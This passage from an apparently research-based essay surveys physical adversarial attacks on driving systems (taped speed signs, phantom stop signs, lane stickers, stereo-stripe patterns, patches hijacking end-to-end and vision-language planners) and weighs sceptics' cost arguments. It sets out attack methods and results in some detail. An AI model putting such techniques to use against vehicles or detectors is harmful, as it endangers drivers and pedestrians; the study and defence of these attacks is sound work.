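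The 40% is therefore a success rate for carefully selected signs, and it doesn't measure hiding, because a sign that the car ignored counted against the attack. But real attackers can also select their signs, which is the main reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the 28 failures in the 2025 study. An attacker who can discard bad patterns cares about the best one, and here the best ones worked lap after lap on a system whose internals nobody outside the company knew.

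McAfee tested two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, that used Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system. Its researchers first used computer-generated stickers to make the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. They then removed stickers one by one and found that the camera still misread the sign when about two inches of black tape extended the middle bar of the 3.

In these cars, a feature called Speed Assist let the driver set the cruise control to the detected limit by pulling a lever twice. In the test, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there. According to Fortune (2020), the company did not consider the issue a serious risk to motorists, and McAfee itself called the work "highly academic at this time".

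The tape had no effect on a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera, though the researchers tested it only briefly. The newest Teslas of the time had stopped using Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read signs at all. Neither company had announced a plan to fix the older cars. In a reply quoted by Claims Journal (2020), Mobileye said that autonomous vehicles would supplement sensing with other sources, such as crowd-sourced maps. A map can correct a misread speed limit, but only if the map is current and the designers give it priority over the camera. Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, told the same outlet that the weakness was not specific to Tesla or Mobileye.

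Direct evidence that a production car can miss a hidden sign is scarcer. Jia and colleagues reported that both a hiding attack and an attack that caused a misreading worked on an unnamed 2021 car. The Irvine group could not reproduce that success on its four models. Both findings may be correct, since the cars were different and a pattern that works on one system can fail on another. But the original result is hard to check because the car was not named.

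### Most new attacks still run on research models

In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), a Tesla Model Y carried a dashcam past signs treated with fluorescent ink, which an ultraviolet lamp lit up. The camera sent its video to a computer, where research models read the signs, so the experiment did not test the car's own sign reader. The hiding attack succeeded against YOLO v3 in 91.59% of frames at 200 lux and 31.48% at 3,000 lux. The follow-up study of fake signs measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 in sunshine, so the ink would probably hide few signs in daylight, even from the research models.

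Attacks from 2026 mostly continue this pattern. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) built a remotely triggered display that uses near-infrared light, which many cameras detect but people can't see. They tested it in the real world on two traffic signs, from up to 20 m away, against 12 machine-learning models. They proposed a simple remedy, a filter that blocks near-infrared light. An attacker could switch the display on before the car first recognises the sign, but would still have to keep the sign hidden until the car could no longer stop.

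Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, addressed the transfer problem that probably contributed to the attacks' failures on production cars. They trained one patch against both YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, adjusting each model's weight during training. On a standard collection of photographs, the patch also lowered the mean average precision of SSD, a detector not used in training, to 32.08, compared with 37.47 for the best earlier patch and 52.07 for a plain white one. They tested the patch on research detectors, using photographs, simulated scenes and camera recordings, and did not measure whether a car's system would retain an object that the patch had hidden.

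## Can an attack steer or stop a car directly?

In some tests, attacks have steered or stopped a car directly. Seeing a sign repeatedly helps a car read it correctly despite an attack, but repeated views give much less protection against attacks on steering and braking. A car that has already detected a stop sign can still respond after losing sight of it, but it can't undo a hard stop or a drift into the next lane. A false obstacle has to last only long enough to trigger the brakes, and a false lane has to divert the steering for only about a second. However, most of the evidence comes from simulators and model vehicles, and the tests on production cars are several years old.

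These attacks should be tested in a closed loop, where the car's reaction changes what its camera records next. If the car steers left, the camera takes its next picture from further left. In an open-loop test, researchers feed the software recorded pictures and note its output, so an early error cannot grow or be corrected.

### Stickers that create a lane

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes closed-loop tests on a production Tesla. The lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, first tried to stop the car from detecting a real lane line. This worked only with patches that the researchers expected a driver to notice. They suspected that Tesla had trained the system on many broken and partly covered lines.

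As with road signs, faking a lane was easier than hiding one. The researchers stuck a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection. The car, which was steering itself, treated them as a continuation of its right-hand lane line and headed into the oncoming lane. The researchers explained that a system good at recognising faint lines may also accept marks that aren't lines. *Too Good to Be Safe* reports a similar result on a Tesla Model S, using unobtrusive markings calculated on the camera image and then transferred to the road.

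Tencent Keen Security Lab had broken into the car's Autopilot computer through a flaw that Tesla later fixed, so it could feed in test pictures and read the network's output. Most outsiders would lack this access, but an attacker could do the same on their own car and then place the stickers where other cars with the same software would pass.

Tesla replied that the lane test was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or the brakes.

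### How a steering error grows

That reply holds only if the driver has time to react. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed an attack to take effect before a driver can. They calculated grey, dirt-like patterns to print on adhesive patches like those road workers use to cover cracks. The pattern makes a lane-detection model output a bent lane. The real lane lines stay visible on the patch and are brighter than the pattern, so a person still sees the correct lane.

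A single wrong camera frame has almost no effect because Openpilot, the program under attack, can change the steering angle by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds. This limits the change to 1.25° before the next frame, which moves a car traveling at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 mm.

The errors compound, because the steering angle keeps growing and the car keeps the sideways speed it has already gained. Suppose that every frame pushes the steering the same way at the maximum rate, and that sideways acceleration is proportional to the steering angle. The car then moves 0.3 mm × n² during the nth frame, and its total shift after n frames is

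0.3 mm × (1² + 2² + … + n²)

| Wrong frames in a row | Time | Sideways shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 0.3 mm |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 17 mm |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 116 mm |
| 14 | 0.7 s | 305 mm |
| 19 | 0.95 s | 741 mm |

According to Sato and colleagues, a car leaves its lane after shifting 285 mm on a local road or 735 mm on a highway, which takes 14 or 19 frames in this idealised case. The times they measured were similar, averaging no more than 0.903 seconds, which is less than the 2.5 seconds they give as a driver's average reaction time.

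Repeated views of the road protect the car from an isolated error, because the program can steer back in any frame where the lane detector recovers. But the attacker can choose the place and needs only about a second of steady errors, or about 19 m of road at 45 mph.

The attack succeeded more than 97.5% of the time in 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives. In a closed-loop simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. The researchers also injected the attack's recorded effects into a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials even with automatic emergency braking switched on. The real-car test shows what the wrong steering would do, but not whether a printed patch on a real road would cause it. The researchers also knew the internals of Openpilot, whose code is public. A closed commercial system would take more work to reverse-engineer.

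Projected lane lines can also mislead a car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* describes closed-loop tests in which a projector cast false lines in front of small model cars travelling at 1 to 2 m/s. The cars steered well away from their normal course. Each car had one camera and no defences, so the result is weak evidence about full-size cars with several sensors.

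### A false object for half a second

An attack can make a car brake without errors building up. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested two production driver-assistance systems with flat images they call phantoms. A pedestrian projected onto the road made a Tesla brake, and a projected road sign made a Mobileye 630 device give false notifications.

In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) describe a closed-loop test on a campus road. They inserted a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's advertisement and played the advertisement on a 42-inch screen. A Tesla Model X driving on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road.

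The shortest effective duration is less certain. The group's website gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla, but Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) for the Mobileye device. The website's figure is probably for the Mobileye.

The Tesla's camera detected a stop sign that its depth sensors did not confirm, but the car treated the sign as real and stopped. Nassi and colleagues think this probably reflects a "better safe than sorry" policy. If the car braked only when all its sensors detected an object, phantoms would rarely stop it, but it might also fail to brake for a real pedestrian whom one sensor had missed. The group instead proposed using four small networks to assess an object's light, context, surface and depth from the camera image. In the group's tests, this method caught 99.4%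 of phantoms with no false alarms.

None of these phantoms contained a calculated perturbation, and a person who looked at the screen at the right moment would also have seen a stop sign. The tests are good evidence that a brief false image can stop a production car, but not that the perturbations studied in the research literature can.

An attack that hides an object generally has to last longer. *RACF* (Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri, 2026) reports closed-loop trials on a QCar 2, a small model car. An adversarial patch appeared after the car had detected a stop sign and hid the sign when the car should have braked. Hiding the sign for half a second prevented 50% of the stops, one second prevented 90%, and three seconds prevented all of them. A car that stored the sign's position, as many commercial cars appear to do, would probably have stopped anyway.

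### Stripes that move an obstacle

Some cars and robots measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

Z = f·B/d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the spacing between the lenses and d is the shift in pixels.

Stripes can mislead the software because each one looks like its neighbours. With a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart, a camera should measure a shift of 8.4 pixels between its two images for a car 10 m away. If the car carries stripes that repeat every four pixels, the software may match a stripe to the wrong neighbour and measure 12.4 or 4.4 pixels. The car then appears to be 6.8 m or 19.1 m away.

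In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) controlled the apparent distance of real obstacles without machine learning, using simple repeating patterns. With the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. They traced the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate their two views, and found a similar weakness in deep-learning models that estimate depth.

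University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) explains that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear closer. In a real-world driving test, half a second of this attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. The test used a real vehicle at a controlled site, but it did not test a production car's own braking system. It is unclear whether the framework's decisions actually controlled the car (a closed-loop test), though this matters less for a false obstacle than for steering, because the first reaction can already cause harm. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also showed in the CARLA simulator that the attack is feasible at up to 40 km/h.

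How dangerous half a second is depends on what the car does afterwards. Braking at 6 m/s² for that long slows it by about 11 km/h. If the program then releases the brakes, a driver behind who keeps a safe distance can probably cope. A car that continues to a full stop, as the Tesla did for the false stop sign, is a greater hazard.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the study, told the university that these errors "can also happen naturally". A striped fence might cause one, so manufacturers have a reason to fix the weakness even if nobody attacks it. The finding is also poor evidence that adversarial machine learning matters, since the attacker gets the same result with ordinary stripes.

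A clean second lens doesn't guarantee a correct distance either. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers put a scratched glass cover over one lens of an Intel RealSense stereo camera. Part of the scene then appeared as a false surface much closer to the camera. The camera and the scene were still, no car was involved, and a real attacker would need physical access to the victim's camera.

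Tsai and colleagues' defence checks the distance from a depth camera against lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. If the two nearly agree, the program keeps the camera's figure. Otherwise, it blends in a corrected figure based on the car's recent readings, giving the correction more weight when the difference is larger. Under strong simulated corruption, the typical error was 35% smaller than with the best forecasting method the group tried for comparison. The defence helps only if the lidar is working properly.

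### Models that turn pictures into a path

Many driving programs detect objects, track them and plan a path in separate steps. An end-to-end model uses one network to turn camera images into a planned path or steering command, and some newer ones also process language. The difference matters for the sceptics' argument because a tracker or a stored sign often kept the car driving correctly after the detector had failed, and an end-to-end model may have no such step.

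*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack meant to lead a car to a destination the attacker chooses. The attacker drives ahead of the victim's car with a screen on the back of their own. The screen shows one of five patches, each calculated to make the victim's model steer straight ahead, or 6° or 18° to either side. A rear-facing camera follows the victim's car, and software estimates how far that car has strayed from the attacker's route and selects the patch that should bring it back.

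A closed loop normally helps the defender, because the victim keeps receiving new pictures and tries to return to its own route. In this attack it also helps the attacker, who can replace a patch that isn't turning the victim sharply enough. The hijacking usually worked, even though the victim's steering changed in the intended direction after only about three-quarters of the switches between patches.

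In closed-loop CARLA tests, SimLingo, which combines vision, language and action, and TCP, which has no language component, each reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. Across both models, the attack succeeded in 25 of 26 runs on routes with one intersection and 20 of 26 on routes with three. The attackers had the models' weights in these tests. On four routes, patches made for one version of TCP also worked well on two other versions, but that kind of transfer is much easier than attacking an unknown commercial system.

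The physical test was far simpler. The researchers used small model vehicles called DonkeyCars on indoor tracks, with a phone as the attacker's screen. They programmed the victim car to always go straight and showed the patches in a fixed sequence. In one of the two settings, the victim steered an average of 20.5° left when shown the left-hand patch and 13.1° right when shown the right-hand one, compared with 1.4° right without any patch. The victim's steering changed what it saw next, but the attacker did not adjust the patches in response. The test shows that a displayed pattern can steer a physical vehicle, but not that an attacker could lead one through traffic.

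A full-size car may have other ways to detect that it is off course, such as the GPS check in two of the programs that Wong and colleagues attacked. The models in the hijacking study also receive GPS data, but as another input to the network rather than as an independent check. Sun and colleagues suggest that future defences compare the camera's view with maps, satellite positions and motion sensors over a longer stretch of driving.

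### Fixed patches and direct access

A fixed patch gives an attacker much less control over a planner than altering the camera's output does. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that score a list of possible paths and select the highest-scoring one. An attacker therefore only has to make a bad path on the list score higher than a good one.

The digital attack changed each pixel of the front camera's picture by at most 8 steps on the 255-step scale. The patch attack pasted a pattern onto pictures of nearby vehicles, covering about half of each. The table gives the share of scenes in which the chosen path led to a collision that was the car's fault.

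| Planner | Clean, digital test | Digital attack | Clean, patch test | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The digital attack raised the collision rate by 18 to 39 percentage points, and the patch raised it by 1 to 12. A random pattern of the same size as the patch changed the rate by less than one point, so the patch did affect some planners. The patch's effect was smaller partly because the researchers used a single patch for all scenes but calculated a new digital perturbation for each picture.

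The digital attacker would also need access to the camera feed. Each perturbation took one to two seconds to calculate on a consumer graphics card, and a moving car would have received many new pictures in that time. The patch figures may be too favourable to the attacker, because the researchers never printed the pattern.

These were open-loop tests on recorded scenes, so the planners could not correct a bad choice. The planners also had no separate check to reject an unsafe path, a safeguard that Bouzidi and colleagues recommend considering. A simple geometric check might catch some of these paths, unless the attack also hid the obstacle from it.

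Patches on roadside advertisements worked better against three vision-language driving models in the CARLA simulator. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* describes a patch on a bus shelter, meant to make the models recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and another on a highway billboard, meant to make them recommend turning into a concrete barrier. The models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with a patch, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. The attack needed no access to the models' internals, but optimising each patch took about 6,000 queries.

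The researchers sampled a frame every half second. If they measured persistence on the same frames, the runs of six to eight wrong answers lasted three to four seconds, longer than the driver reaction time that Sato and colleagues used. The researchers ran the scenarios in a closed loop, but their success rates count recommended actions, not collisions.

An end-to-end model may drive badly when its cameras are disturbed, even if it has other sensors. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two models in closed-loop CARLA runs and disturbed only the cameras. It simulated electromagnetic interference, blur from sound waves and digitally added ghost objects. In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99%. This score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic offences, so a car can lose nearly all of it by getting stuck or by crashing. The tests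 covered a single route of 1,130 m, and none of the attacks used a printed pattern.

End-to-end models weaken the sceptics' argument that later steps will correct the detector's mistakes. Adding language to these models has not helped much so far, as the attack hijacked SimLingo as often as TCP. But the sceptics can fairly reply that the strongest results depend on knowledge of the model, thousands of queries or control of the camera feed, and that the physical evidence comes from a small model car indoors. It is still unclear how an end-to-end model in a production car would respond to a printed patch.

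### Malicious use on public roads

None of these studies documents a malicious attack on a public road, and the explicit statements about real cases are old. Tesla wrote in its 2019 reply to Tencent Keen Security Lab that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by the research. A 2020 version of *Phantom of the ADAS* stated that attacks of this kind had "not yet been encountered in the wild". In 2026, Sun and colleagues still illustrated the danger with hypothetical victims, such as a taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city.

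The lack of known cases is better evidence about some attacks than others. Stickers or a patch on the road stay in place, and people would probably notice if several cars left their lane at the same spot. A phantom on a billboard leaves no evidence at the scene, as Nassi and colleagues point out, and a car that brakes for one behaves much like a car with an ordinary fault. Without the camera's recording, an investigator might never know that someone had caused the braking.

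## Why would an attacker use an adversarial example when simpler means exist?

Nobody has documented a malicious adversarial attack on a public road, possibly because people who want to cause a crash have easier ways to do it. This gives sceptics another reason to call such attacks a curiosity. The Illinois group doubted that altered signs would work from a moving car. Sceptics who make the later argument accept that the signs can work, but think attackers will rarely bother with them.

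### Knocking over the sign

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. None of this takes any knowledge of machine learning. Knocking the sign over also defeats every detector from every distance and angle and in any light, which researchers have struggled to achieve with printed patterns.

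They also pointed out that wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, people wear T-shirts printed with speed limits, and detectors miss some ordinary signs. A safe self-driving car has to cope with all of this, and one that copes with a missing sign should also cope with a sign that an attacker has hidden.

The point about the attacker's choice is convincing for a single junction. The point about the car describes how a safe car should behave rather than how existing cars do. The simulated car in the Irvine group's tests had no such protection and crossed the stop line when SysAdv hid the sign. The point also applies better to missing signs than to fake ones, because a car can slow down at every unmarked junction but can't ignore every stop sign in case one is fake. However, attackers can also fake a sign by simple means, since the phantom stop sign that halted a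 Tesla was an ordinary picture.

Human checks make simpler means even more attractive. Other researchers had suggested altering a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that people can review the photographs and that a wrongly fined driver can contest the ticket. Someone avoiding fines would do better with fake mud or a spray meant to overexpose the picture, because these also keep a human reviewer from reading the plate. If a forger makes a bank's software read too large a sum on a cheque, the bank likewise still has a picture showing the true sum.

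Some attackers do not need to alter their inputs. They can submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. This takes 20 tries on average against a model that is 95% accurate and 10 against one that is 90% accurate. Many defences against adversarial examples make this attack easier because they reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented on this point in the same paper, arguing that for security, the frequency of errors on ordinary inputs often matters less than whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. Which view fits depends on the attacker's goal. A random mistake is enough for someone who wants to get any one forbidden picture past a filter, but someone who wants a particular speed limit misread on every approach needs a repeatable error.

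Training a model to resist adversarial examples doesn't necessarily protect it from simple attacks. Gilmer and colleagues tested a model for recognizing handwritten digits that nobody had yet broken with the small pixel changes it was trained to resist. Without using the model's internals, they drew a line across each picture at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. When they changed the background freely and left the digit intact, the model failed every time.

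### Breaking into the software instead

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023, first published in 2020), the security expert Schneier extends the argument from objects to computers. An intruder could break into the system and swap the labels "gun" and "turtle" instead of printing a turtle that a classifier labels a gun. Schneier considers this far easier, and a robust model would not prevent it. He compares the situation to cryptography, where academics break ciphers mathematically but real attackers mostly exploit faults in the surrounding software.

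Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, agree that if an attacker already has access to the computer, conventional attacks on an AI component are often more practical than mathematical ones. They cite a malicious package that attackers published in late 2022 under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. The package copied usernames and files from the machines that installed it. They also cite the discovery in early 2024 that the model-sharing site Hugging Face was hosting more than 100 malicious models.

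These cases show that attackers reach AI developers through ordinary software, but they don't show anyone breaking in to change a model's output, as happens in Schneier's example. For cars, it is also a big assumption that the attacker has access. Any passer-by can put a sticker on a sign, whereas Tencent Keen Security Lab needed a software flaw to get into the Tesla's computer.

Schneier concedes part of this. An attacker who feeds a system a misleading input is using it as its makers intended, which is much safer than breaking into a network. This approach may also scale better than hacking computers one at a time.

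### What phishers did to a commercial detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what attackers actually do. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then studied a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal from its customers. The detector uses several image classifiers to check features such as logos and login forms, and sends pages it is unsure about to human analysts. In July 2022 it sent them 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these, stopping once they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the others had confused the detector only because they differed from its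 training data, for instance by showing a new logo.

The researchers counted the tactics in the 100 pages, some of which used more than one:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
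| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Phishers have used tricks like these against text-reading software for decades, and none of them requires computing a gradient. The study is good evidence that simple methods still cause problems for a commercial detector.

The study is weaker evidence that nobody uses calculated perturbations, because the researchers examined only pages that had left the detector unsure. A highly effective perturbation would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the analysts would never have seen it. It is also very hard to tell from a finished page how its author designed it. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that only the attacker could settle the matter, and they write in their 2023 poster, "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)".

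The paper's title is also narrower than it may seem, because an attacker can find an adversarial example without using a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can make random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat.

### Where the attacker's costs lie

Attackers have practical reasons to guess. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as having four layers, with the content classifiers that researchers usually attack in the last one. The earlier layers check whether a program is sending the post, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether the account behaves like a spammer's. The check for automation blocks attacks that send many queries in a short time. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer was responsible, so doesn't know what to change.

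A 2021 contest gives some idea of how much human effort an attack takes. Entrants had to change the code of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winners, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, used only 320 queries but finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. A competitor working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, probably with automation.

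The winners had planned to build substitute models of the detectors, the standard black-box method, but this would have taken too many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. Because the number of queries counted toward the score, the contest rewarded patience more than a criminal market would. Even so, it shows that an attack using few queries can take weeks of skilled work.

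Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, also thought the mathematics was the cheap part. In an exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, he said the expense lies in engineering a tool that produces varied attacks "with no obvious watermarks". An attacker who sends out thousands of copies of one adversarial example gives defenders a pattern to block.

### What practitioners have met

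Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who work with AI whether they had seen anyone circumvent their AI systems. About 17% said yes, which is 24 people. Their descriptions break down as follows:

| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Attack on a model's inputs | 3 |
| Attack on a model's training data | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
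| Other conventional attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too little detail to classify | 9 |

Two of the three attacks on inputs were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. None of the three clearly involved a calculated perturbation. In answer to another question, one respondent described users who guessed in an organised way, much as the phishers did, by trying different comments to learn what set off a spam filter and sharing the results with others.

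These numbers are not a reliable estimate for the industry, because the researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and online communities. The survey also could not count attacks that no one had noticed, and replies too vague to classify outnumbered those that described an attack on a model.

More recent statements often rely on the same evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, as do Smith and Ingram. The number of papers making the claim is therefore a poor guide to how often anyone has checked it.

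The prevalence of simple attacks is also no reason to relax. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) considers unsophisticated attacks more probable than calculated ones and "just as hard to defend against". But the evidence does affect how much a company should spend on resisting calculated perturbations in particular.

### When does a robust model pay for itself?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) turn this into a calculation in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They compare an ordinary model with accuracy A to a robust model with lower accuracy A − z. A share p of inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error on an attacked input costs cₐ.

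They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that none succeeds against the robust one. The robust model then treats an attacked input like any other and gets it wrong with probability 1 − A + z. The expected cost per input is

ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

In each line, the first term is the cost of errors on ordinary inputs and the second is the cost of errors on attacked ones. The robust model saves cₐp(A − z) on attacked inputs and loses cₙ(1 − p)z on ordinary ones. It is the cheaper choice if the saving is larger than the loss, which means that

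z < cₐpA / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

If both errors are equally harmful, the right-hand side reduces to Ap. Raff and colleagues give an example in which a model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The robust model can lose at most 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95 percentage points, so its accuracy must stay above 94.05%.

A count of 10,000 inputs, 100 of them attacks, gives the same result. The ordinary model makes 495 errors on the 9,900 ordinary inputs and fails on all 100 attacks, which is 595 errors in total. A robust model with an accuracy of 94.05% also makes 595 errors. It stops the attacks, but its extra mistakes on ordinary inputs cancel the benefit.

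The result changes greatly when attacks cost more than ordinary errors. Raff and colleagues accept that the two costs may differ by orders of magnitude. A bank that wrongly approves a loan to an ordinary customer may recover the money through the courts, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. The table applies the formula to a model that is 95% accurate and shows the most accuracy, in percentage points, that a robust model can lose and still break even.

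| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attacked error costs 10 times as much | Attacked error costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

At a cost ratio of 100 and an attack rate of 1%, the tolerable loss of accuracy is about 48 points, so a robust model that was wrong more than half the time would still be the better choice. Raff and colleagues therefore need more than the formula to conclude that most companies can do without robust models. They add their own judgement that attacks are rare for most companies, especially attacks that require full knowledge of the model.

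### What the cost model leaves out

Several of the simplifications favour the robust model. Real attacks on ordinary models often fail, and Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. If a third of attacks succeed, every figure in the table falls by two-thirds. Robust models also don't stop every attack, as the lines drawn across digits showed. If the robust model stops half of the attacks, the tolerable loss at a 1% attack rate falls from 0.95 to 0.48 points with equal costs, and from about 48 to 32 points with a cost ratio of 100.

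The formula also leaves out the cost of training. According to Raff and colleagues, a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing to train. Suppose that every error costs the same, that attacks make up 1% of inputs and that robustness lowers accuracy by 0.5 points. The robust model then avoids 4,500 errors per million inputs. Over a million predictions, it is worth building only if the extra training costs less than those errors would.

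Another simplification, treating the attack rate p as fixed, biases the formula against the robust model. A fraudster who finds an input that works will use it again, so if a company chooses the ordinary model because attacks are rare, p may rise sharply soon afterward.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduced an older comparison that used measured results instead of assuming perfect robustness. One robust image classifier was better than an undefended one only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. Another was more accurate than the first on ordinary pictures and harder to attack than the undefended model, but it was not the best choice at any attack rate.

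Companies also have options other than the two models in the formula. Raff and colleagues recommend making a model harder to access, retraining it regularly so that old attacks stop working, and checking a random sample of its outputs by hand. *Hacking AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also expects protection to come mainly from the system around the model, with backup components and human oversight.

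Random checks can also replace a guess about p with a measurement. If reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen inputs and find no attacks, the attack rate is probably below 0.1%, since 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) is 0.0998%. With equal costs, the robust model would then have to lose less than a tenth of a point to be worth using. This works only if the reviewers can recognise attacks, which Apruzzese and colleagues found difficult even when examining suspicious pages.

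Raff and colleagues recommend considering robust models for governments, banks, and companies that supply models to other businesses. They see a particular need where customers receive the model itself, as with antivirus software, because an attacker can then examine it directly. They also expect that if companies improve only their conventional security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest ones left.

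### Deniability

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that a subtle attack can be easier to deny and can go undetected for longer. Someone will probably report a fallen stop sign because it affects every driver, but a road crew may leave a sign with stickers alone for months because people can still read it.

Deniability is a plausible advantage in attacks on road signs, but no known attacker has relied on it. The phishing study offers indirect evidence that attackers value inputs people still accept, because a phishing page has to look right to its victims while it confuses the detector. The phishers in the study managed this with blurring and cropping, though, so deniability doesn't always require calculating an adversarial perturbation.

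### Reuse and scale

An adversarial example is expensive to design but cheap to reuse. Suppose a pattern costs $5,000 to design and $10 per copy, while a cruder method needs no design but costs $60 per use. The pattern saves $50 each time, so it becomes cheaper overall after 100 uses. Someone who wants to disrupt one junction will never reach that number, but someone attacking an online service might reach it within minutes.

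There is experimental evidence that attackers can reuse an adversarial example. The printed speed-limit signs that fooled Harman's test car did so on almost every lap, and a hosted classifier will give the same answer to the same file until its owner changes something. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) adds that software can generate adversarial examples automatically, and so in large numbers. These sources show that attackers could work at scale, but not that any have. Defences can also make repetition harder. Facebook's first layer of defence looks for automation, and changing a model every few months forces the attacker to design a new example.

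### Cheaper tools

*Zen And The Art Of Adversarial ML*, a 2021 talk at the Black Hat security conference, advised its audience to store adversarial examples, the settings that produced them and trained substitute models, predicting that these would "lower costs long-term". The equipment is already cheap, as the Irvine group's lead author said of stickers for production cars. The skill needed to find a pattern that works is a larger obstacle.

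McAfee's test on two Teslas is better evidence, because skilled work with computer-generated stickers led to an attack that needed only a strip of black tape. Anyone who read about the result could have copied it without knowing any machine learning. The sceptics' comparison between a difficult calculated attack and an easy crude one therefore applies mainly to the first attacker. For later attackers, the calculated attack may be as easy as the crude one until the manufacturer fixes the weakness.

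### Attacks that nobody reports

An absence of reports is informative only if victims would notice an attack, understand it and tell someone. The phishing study gives reason to doubt that they would notice or understand it. A page that fooled the detector completely would have drawn no attention, and specialists couldn't say for certain how the suspicious pages had been made. The survey gives some reason to doubt that victims would tell anyone. Nine of the 24 people who had seen a circumvention gave no usable description of it, and one person declined to take part because of confidentiality.

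Poor detection weakens the sceptics' evidence but doesn't support the other side, because it could equally hide many attacks or few. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore support research on forensic methods for determining from an input whether someone computed it as an adversarial example.

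## How does the argument fare for surveillance cameras and military imaging?

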